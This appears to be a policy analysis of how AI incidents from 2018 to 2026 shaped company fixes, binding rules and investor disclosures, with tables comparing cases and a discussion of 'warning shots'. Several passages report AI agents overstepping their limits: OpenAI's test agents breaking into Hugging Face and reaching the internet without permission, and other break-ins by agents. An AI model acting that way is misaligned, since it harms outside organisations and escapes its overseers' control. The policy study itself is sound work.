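| Case | Harm shared by major powers | Institution in place | Clear facts | Authority to act | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stricter bank rules and a new board |
| WannaCry | Largely | Only nationally | Yes | Only nationally | Very little |
| COVID-19 | Yes, but unequally | Weak | No | No | Little that binds anyone |
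| Three Mile Island | No | Yes | After inquiries | Only nationally | No treaty |
| Chernobyl | Mainly the Soviet Union and Europe | Yes | Not at first | No | Two treaties in five months |
| Bhopal | No | Partly | Disputed | No | A labour treaty in 1993 |
| CT overdoses | No | Not for this purpose | Yes | Only nationally | None |

Chernobyl fits the conditions poorly, even though Wilkinson and colleagues cite it as a success. The fallout did little harm in the United States, the Soviet government hid the facts, and nobody could force states to sign a notification agreement. The secrecy may even have helped by showing why states needed a duty to notify each other. The conditions seem more relevant to demanding rules, such as capital requirements for banks, than to a promise to warn neighbouring countries. They are a reasonable checklist, but they come from only three main cases, whose outcomes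 were already known, so they remain untested.

The paper appeared in March 2026. By September, the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents, after breaches that did far less damage than Chernobyl. Countries may be able to agree to exchange warnings without a disaster, although nobody has shown that the channel works. For stricter rules, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties in advance and giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in a crisis. They consider such rules difficult partly because China won't accept inspections that let outsiders see the inner workings of its models.

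### Where the comparison with AI fails

These industries took years to change. Some members resisted INPO during its first five years, Responsible Care started almost five years after Bhopal, and the rise in safety patents became statistically clear only in 2013. Reactors run for decades, so a lesson from one accident stays useful for a long time. But if an AI developer's computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, it grows about a thousandfold in five years. A safety standard that takes five years to spread may be out of date before most companies follow it.

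The small number of frontier developers should make it easier for them to police each other, as it did for the nuclear operators. But electricity companies mostly served separate regions, so one that shut down a reactor for repairs seldom lost customers to another, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers. Unlike the nuclear operators, they don't insure each other's accidents, and no American regulator can withdraw a licence to train a model. King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits how far members of an industry can penalise one another, a problem AI companies already face when they discuss slowing down. An American industry group would also leave out Chinese developers, whose models people can download and run anywhere.

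Harm from AI is also harder to see. Swedish instruments detected Chernobyl's radiation from more than 1,000 kilometres away, chemical plants report their emissions by weight, and hospitals can compare scanners' radiation doses before buying. But some organisations didn't notice that Claude had broken into their systems. Buyers can't easily compare how likely two models are to break in, so they may not reward the safer one as hospitals did.

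King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries because outsiders lack the data. They could judge Responsible Care only because plants had been reporting their emissions since 1987, two years before the programme began. Governments that want to know in 2036 whether today's AI safety measures worked would need to start collecting comparable records now, including from companies that haven't had an accident.

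## What the cases have in common and where they differ

After almost every incident described so far, the company involved changed something within four weeks. Some governments imposed a binding rule within days, but others took more than a year or never imposed one.

In the table, "first company response" means the first change to a product or practice. "Binding rule" means a law in force or an official order, even one that applies to a single company. Unless marked otherwise, days are counted from the event or from the day the public learned of it, whichever was later.

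| Case | Type of shock | Harm | Who got the blame | Days to first company response | Days to first binding rule | What changed | Has it lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash, March 2018 | Accident | One death | The safety driver and Uber | 0 or 1 | 8 (Arizona's suspension) | Constraints, perhaps goals | No, Uber resumed tests after nine months |
| Cruise crash, October 2023 | Accident, then poor disclosure | One serious injury | Cruise | 24 | 22 (California's suspension) | Constraints, then resources | For Cruise, but not for Waymo |
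| Biden robocall, January 2024 | Malicious use | 9,581 deceptive calls | Steve Kramer and Lingo Telecom | Unclear | 18 (FCC ruling) | Constraints | For calls, but not for campaign ads |
| Taylor Swift images, January 2024 | Malicious use | Sexual fakes, one with 45 million views | Anonymous users and X | A few | About 480 (Take It Down Act) | Constraints | Yes |
| Chatbot suicides, first suit October 2024 | Accident, with the cause disputed | Several deaths | Character.AI and OpenAI | Within weeks | Over 400 (California's chatbot law) | Constraints | Yes, though some safeguards work badly |
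| Claude espionage campaign, 2025 | Malicious use | A handful of intrusions | A Chinese state group | Within 10 of Anthropic noticing | None | Anthropic's filters | Unclear |
| Grok images, from 31 December 2025 | Malicious use | Millions of sexualised images | xAI | 8 | 10 (Indonesia's block) | Constraints | The blocks ended, but later bans remain |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting, February 2026 | Malicious use, with the chatbot's role disputed | Eight people killed | The shooter and OpenAI | 16 | None known | Liability, perhaps goals | Too early to tell |
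| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Demonstrated capability | None known | Nobody | 0 | 55 to 84 (repair deadlines for US agencies) | Resources and constraints | Partly, through tiers of access |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Accident during testing | Stolen credentials and datasets | OpenAI | Within days | No new rule; EU demands under an old one within about 90 | All three | New monitoring, but only a two-week training pause |

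The four fastest rules took effect within 22 days, and in each case officials used a power they already had. Arizona and California could stop a company from testing on their roads, Indonesia could block a website, and the FCC could reinterpret a law from 1991. Congress and California's legislature needed more than 400 days to bring a new law into force. But officials with a suitable power don't always use it quickly. The EU's AI Act already covered OpenAI when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and by early December the European Commission was still preparing a formal investigation.

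Companies mostly reversed the changes they could reverse on their own. Uber was testing again after nine months, Anthropic released a model in the same class as Mythos after nine weeks, and OpenAI restarted its paused training after two weeks. The new laws have lasted longer so far, although Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok within about three weeks. Cruise withdrew permanently, but mainly because its owner stopped funding it.

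### Seven explanations and the cases against them

In these cases, the size of the harm did not determine how quickly governments made rules. Eight people died in the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and no binding rule on chatbots seems to have followed by early December. The robocalls led to a ruling in 18 days, although they injured nobody. A speaker quoted in *AI risks are here*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said that the biggest event doesn't always bring new regulation, because timing, public pressure and media reaction matter too. The size of the harm probably has more influence on what a company pays afterwards, since more victims can bring more lawsuits.

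An identifiable victim makes a problem easier to understand. Ted Cruz campaigned for the Take It Down Act with the story of one Texas schoolgirl, and Megan Garcia told the Senate about her son. But Claude Mythos had no known victims, and it still led officials in several countries to meet with banks and prompted the White House to consider new rules.

The kind of victim may also affect how a company responds. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) contrasts two incidents involving Microsoft. The company published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, while it launched an official inquiry within a month of an incident that harmed an organisation. This may be because an organisation has lawyers and business contacts that ordinary users lack. But the incidents happened years apart, and Microsoft may instead have become more careful.

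The chatbot suicides suggest that governments can respond strongly even when the cause, and therefore who is responsible, is not clear. Nobody has proved in court that a chatbot caused any of the deaths, yet California passed a law and eight states sued OpenAI.

Richards and colleagues found a similar pattern in 962 entries from the AI Incident Database. Editors had tagged 48 of these as having a response. One known organisation had both built and deployed the system in 45% of all the entries, but in only 33% of those with a response. Entries with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of all the entries and 29% of those with a response.

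When nobody knew who had made a deepfake, the tagged responses came from victims, schools and lawmakers demanding action, so these figures don't mean that anonymous wrongdoers are more accountable. Only 5 of the 163 tagged reports were official, voluntary statements by a developer or deployer. In 2023, students at a New Jersey high school allegedly circulated fake nude images of more than 30 girls. Police recovered none of the images, but one of the girls and her mother lobbied in Washington, two members of Congress reintroduced a bill, and New Jersey promised a new law. Richards and colleagues suggest that people demanded new laws because the existing ones offered the victims so little help.

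The explanation that a proposal had been drafted in advance fits more of the cases. The FCC had opened its inquiry into AI calls before the Biden robocall, a Minnesota senator had introduced her nudification bill a year before the Grok images, and members of Congress had proposed laws on sexual deepfakes before the images of Swift. But Public Citizen's petition for a rule on AI-made campaign ads also predated the robocall, and the Federal Election Commission still decided against a rule, so a draft can't help much if the people who would have to adopt it don't want it.

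The visa applications did almost no damage, yet they prompted October's federal directive on disclosing incidents, perhaps because the harm was to the state itself. However, the hackers who used Claude in 2025 targeted government agencies, among others, and no binding rule followed. Governments may act faster when an incident affects their own systems, but the rules they adopt aren't necessarily stronger. The directive, for example, defines no penalty.

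Cruise's experience suggests that concealment makes the consequences worse, since California suspended its permits partly because the company had misrepresented safety information. But Google, which probably kept quiet about Gemini's break-ins for about seven weeks, has faced no known penalty. The difference may be that Cruise needed a permit and had a duty to report its crash, while no law clearly required Google to report anything.

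The race models emphasise competition, and Waymo's growth after Cruise's accident fits that explanation. OpenAI's training pause and its shelved model fit it less well, but those delays lasted weeks or a couple of months, so they show only that companies in a close race sometimes accept short delays.

### Someone a regulator can reach

Abraham and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on whether anybody controls the technology. They contrast Uber's fleet with anonymous deepfake makers. They found that press-reported incidents with self-driving cars surged after fatal crashes in 2016 and 2018, then returned to their usual level within 6 to 12 months. Deepfake incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months, even after the researchers adjusted for public attention and the availability of the tools.

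Researchers also looked for changes after particular interventions. Deepfake incidents fell significantly after TikTok introduced a policy on them in August 2020, but not after broader measures such as the EU's AI Act. The policy could plausibly have had this effect, since platforms can remove content from millions of screens at once. But the database contained very few deepfake incidents in 2020, so the apparent effect depends on a handful of reports. The same research showed that the database barely tracks real self-driving car collisions. The 6-to-12-month cycle may therefore reflect how long newspapers cover crashes rather than how long companies stay careful.

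The Grok case supports this explanation, because xAI controlled the image editor and could change it overnight. The Hugging Face breach shows the limits of the explanation, because no government imposed a new binding rule on OpenAI, even though everyone soon knew that its agents were responsible and where to find the company.

### Incidents that changed little

The AI Incident Database had nearly 1,700 entries by September 2026, so the ten cases in the table amount to less than 1% of the incidents its editors thought worth recording. As far as anyone knows, most of the other incidents changed little, even when the harm was serious.

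In Chicago, a man spent nearly a year in jail on a murder charge that relied on ShotSpotter, a system that tries to locate gunfire from sound recordings. Prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence. Richards and colleagues found no official response tagged in the database for this incident. Among all the incidents in which police or another government body had used the AI system, they found a tagged response only for Detroit, where police tightened their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. A missing tag doesn't prove that nobody acted. The database's editors began tagging responses only in 2023, and Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in 2024 after years of criticism.

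In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithm cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) found no mention of this kind of risk in the annual reports of Google's parent company, Alphabet, before or after the change. The damage to press freedom harmed the news sites and their readers, who would have struggled to bring a claim against Google.

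In late May 2026, OpenAI's staff also noticed an agent reaching the internet without permission, and the tests continued. If the July attack on Hugging Face had failed, outsiders would probably never have learned of this warning.

Incidents after which nothing happened matter for judging the explanations above, because researchers and journalists usually choose cases in which something followed. Suppose (with invented numbers) that there have been 1,000 incidents, and that somebody had already drafted a relevant rule before 800 of them. Governments adopted a rule after 16 of the 800 incidents with a draft and 4 of the 200 without one. That is 2% of each group, so having a draft made no difference. But anyone who looked only at the 20 incidents that led to a rule would conclude that drafts are very important, because 80% of those incidents had one.

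The seven explanations are also hard to separate. If each is either present or absent, there are 128 possible combinations, and ten cases can cover at most ten. The Grok scandal, for example, combined a large harm, identifiable victims, a clear cause and drafts waiting. The cases also influence one another. OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its records, and Anthropic's disclosures added to the pressure on Google. A historian can still use documents and dates to show that a factor mattered in one case, but not how often it matters in general. The EU's nudification ban, for instance, was not in the Commission's draft from before the Grok scandal.

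Better evidence would come from selecting incidents before anyone knows what follows. A researcher could take every incident above a set level of harm in one quarter, record features such as whether there was a named victim or a draft rule, and check two years later what companies and governments had done. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent". *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) makes a start by building a taxonomy of responses from 9,705 news articles. Because it relies on press coverage, it will miss companies that quietly fixed a problem.

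### Share prices, company reports and laws

If investors punish companies for AI incidents, a company has a financial reason to prevent them even without a new law. Researchers measure investors' reactions with abnormal returns, the part of a share price change that general market movements can't explain. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average short-term abnormal loss of 21.04% at five American firms that had AI incidents. The whole financial industry lost 0.13% over three days.

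The figures for the five firms are weak evidence that investors punish AI incidents heavily, because one very bad case can dominate such a small sample. If four firms had lost 5% each, the fifth would have had to lose about 85% to produce the reported average, and a company in that much trouble probably has problems besides AI. The loss for the industry is so small that normal price movements could easily produce it. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, with hundreds of cases to study, researchers disagree about whether share prices fall on average.

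Allmendinger and colleagues used a much larger sample to study what companies tell investors. American law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers used AI models to sort 9,001 incidents and 18,229 company filings into 24 types of risk. They had filings from before and after 1,901 of the incidents, so they could check whether the company had already mentioned that type of risk and whether the incident changed what it disclosed.

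| What happened to the company's filings | Share of the 1,901 incidents |
|---|---|
| The type of risk appeared both before and after the incident | 44.5% |
| It appeared only after the incident | 5.2% |
| It appeared only before the incident | 0.4% |
| It appeared neither before nor after | 50.0% |

Only 23 incidents, about 1%, led a company to revise its existing warning to mention the incident's technology, product or harm. After one of these, a fatal Tesla crash, the company's next filing named its Full Self-Driving feature. Companies reported another 33 incidents themselves. The filings did not specifically reflect the remaining incidents, about 97% of the total.

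Companies did disclose more over time. The share of incidents whose risk type they had never mentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But disclosure of many types of risk increased together after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, rather than one at a time after individual incidents. ChatGPT's release seems to have changed what companies told investors more than hundreds of accidents did. Stricter laws on technology companies that came into force in the same period may also explain part of the increase.

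The filings also covered some harms much better than others. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk, before or after the incident, for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and wrong answers, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues think this is because a crash can cost the company money, while damage to public debate rarely gives anyone a claim against the company, which is another example of the hazard externality.

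But a company's filings may not reflect its behaviour, since it may fix a product without telling investors or add a warning without fixing anything. Facebook shut down its face recognition in 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement, and Allmendinger and colleagues attribute changes like this to pressure from courts, regulators and the press, not to disclosure. One incident may also be too small to matter to investors in a company as large as Alphabet, even if it matters a great deal to the victim. The sample leaves out companies that weren't publicly listed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused most of the breaches of 2026. OpenAI would have ranked second in the sample by number of recorded incidents, behind Alphabet.

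There is even less research on legislation. *Risky Artificial Intelligence* (Lupo, 2023) reviewed how accidents shaped the regulation of cars, aircraft and oil platforms, then compared three databases of AI incidents with the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The proposal's priorities only partly matched the incidents. Self-driving vehicles accounted for almost 9% of the incidents in one database but weren't on the proposal's list of high-risk uses, perhaps because the EU regulates vehicle safety through other laws. The proposal was strict about AI in courts, though another database contained only 11 incidents from the justice sector.

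Lupo thinks it plausible that widely publicised scandals influenced which systems the list included, though he says he couldn't assess how far incidents influenced the Commission. His example is COMPAS, an American program that estimates whether offenders will reoffend, which critics accused of racial bias. He also examined 108 documents on AI ethics and found that only three mentioned investigating incidents and none set out an organised system for analysing them. People who wrote early rules for AI were evidently responding more to general fears about the technology than to records of past incidents.

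### Is a warning shot enough?

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect governments to act only after something terrible happens. Cuthbertson (2025), in *It’s going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety*, reported this view and the worry that by then it may be too late. The hopeful version of this view is that a smaller disaster will come first and make strong rules politically possible.

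The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 is a favourite example. Americans already knew about Soviet rockets and nuclear weapons, but a satellite over their heads made the danger feel real. Congress passed a large education law within a year, and the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959. However, Sputnik made the United States compete harder with the Soviet Union. A government that sees a rival's AI carry out an impressive attack could react the same way.

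Sceptics argue that the public won't necessarily see an AI disaster as evidence that AI is dangerous. For example, an AI system managing intensive care machines in many hospitals might cause thousands of deaths. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update, while lawyers would prefer whatever explanation protected their clients. By the time investigators found the real cause, most people would have settled on an explanation or lost interest. On this view, people change their minds after an incident only if they already believed that such an event would be a sign of danger, recognise it quickly, and know what to do next. Advocates who hope a disaster will persuade the public would therefore have to persuade people before it happens.

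This argument is persuasive about confusing events. But if people need to hold a theory of AI danger before an incident can alarm them, the incident will mostly strengthen the opinions of those who were already worried. Others may reasonably ask whether the incident is evidence for the theory.

A more detailed version of the sceptical case is that an event must meet several conditions to work as a warning shot. The event has to come early enough, be sudden, vivid and surprising, and be clearly due to AI. It must also make people want to restrain AI instead of using more of it, and a workable policy should be ready. Most scenarios that people discuss fail at least one of these conditions.

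| Possible warning shot | Why people would notice | What could weaken the response |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic that someone caused with AI's help | Sudden and deadly on a large scale | Investigators may never prove AI's role, and governments would want AI to help develop treatments |
| An AI-run attack on power, water or fuel supplies | It disrupts daily life | People are used to cyberattacks, and defenders may simply buy more AI |
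| Armed robots used against civilians | The pictures would be frightening | Armies and police adopt them gradually, and many people prefer losing machines to losing soldiers |
| AI that speeds up military targeting | Officers see the effect directly | Much of it is secret, and its success encourages armies to use more |

Past attacks support the view that vividness matters. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security industry. In 2021, criminals attacked only the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but the company shut down its pipeline, and the resulting petrol queues got the White House involved.

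The breaches of 2026 met some of these conditions. Few people disputed that AI had carried them out, because the companies admitted it. Many were surprised that an agent had hacked another company during a test. GovAI had published a list of specific reforms before Washington acted. But the breaches weren't vivid, since nobody was hurt and some of the victims hadn't noticed. Experts also disagreed about whether the cause was uncontrollable models or careless security, which suggest different remedies.

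The breaches helped to produce an accord, a task force and official guidance, but none of these measures forces a developer to slow down or pay a penalty. Governments also wanted access to models like Mythos for their own defence, as the sceptics would have predicted.

People might react less to later incidents as they get used to them, which psychologists call habituation. They can stop reacting because they have learned what to expect and a tenth similar breach tells them little, but they can also get used to a danger that is still growing. The AI-made campaign ads of 2026 look like an example of a growing danger, since they brought no federal rule even though campaigns spent thousands of times as much on them as in 2024. But the Grok images drew a faster official response than the images of Taylor Swift had two years earlier, perhaps because there were so many more Grok images. The run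 of disclosures in September also seems to have increased the pressure on the White House. So far, incidents seem to have more effect when they happen within a few weeks than when they are spread over years.

How officials present the information may matter too. In experiments on climate change, Rachit Dubey found that people saw more urgency in a chart showing whether a lake had frozen each winter than in one showing temperatures rising gradually. An AI regulator could similarly announce each quarter whether any developer's agent had broken into an outside organisation. The public would probably find that easier to follow than a database total that rises by 33 a day.

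Governments can pass binding AI rules without a catastrophe. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, when no AI disaster had occurred, and the Act's duties for developers of powerful models are now law. We don't yet know whether a disaster would make much stricter rules possible, because no AI incident has killed hundreds of people or stopped a country's power supply. It is also too early to conclude that the 2026 breaches won't lead to a law. By early December, only about four and a half months had passed since OpenAI's admission, whereas the Take It Down Act became law 16 months after the Swift images. A new Congress also meets in January.
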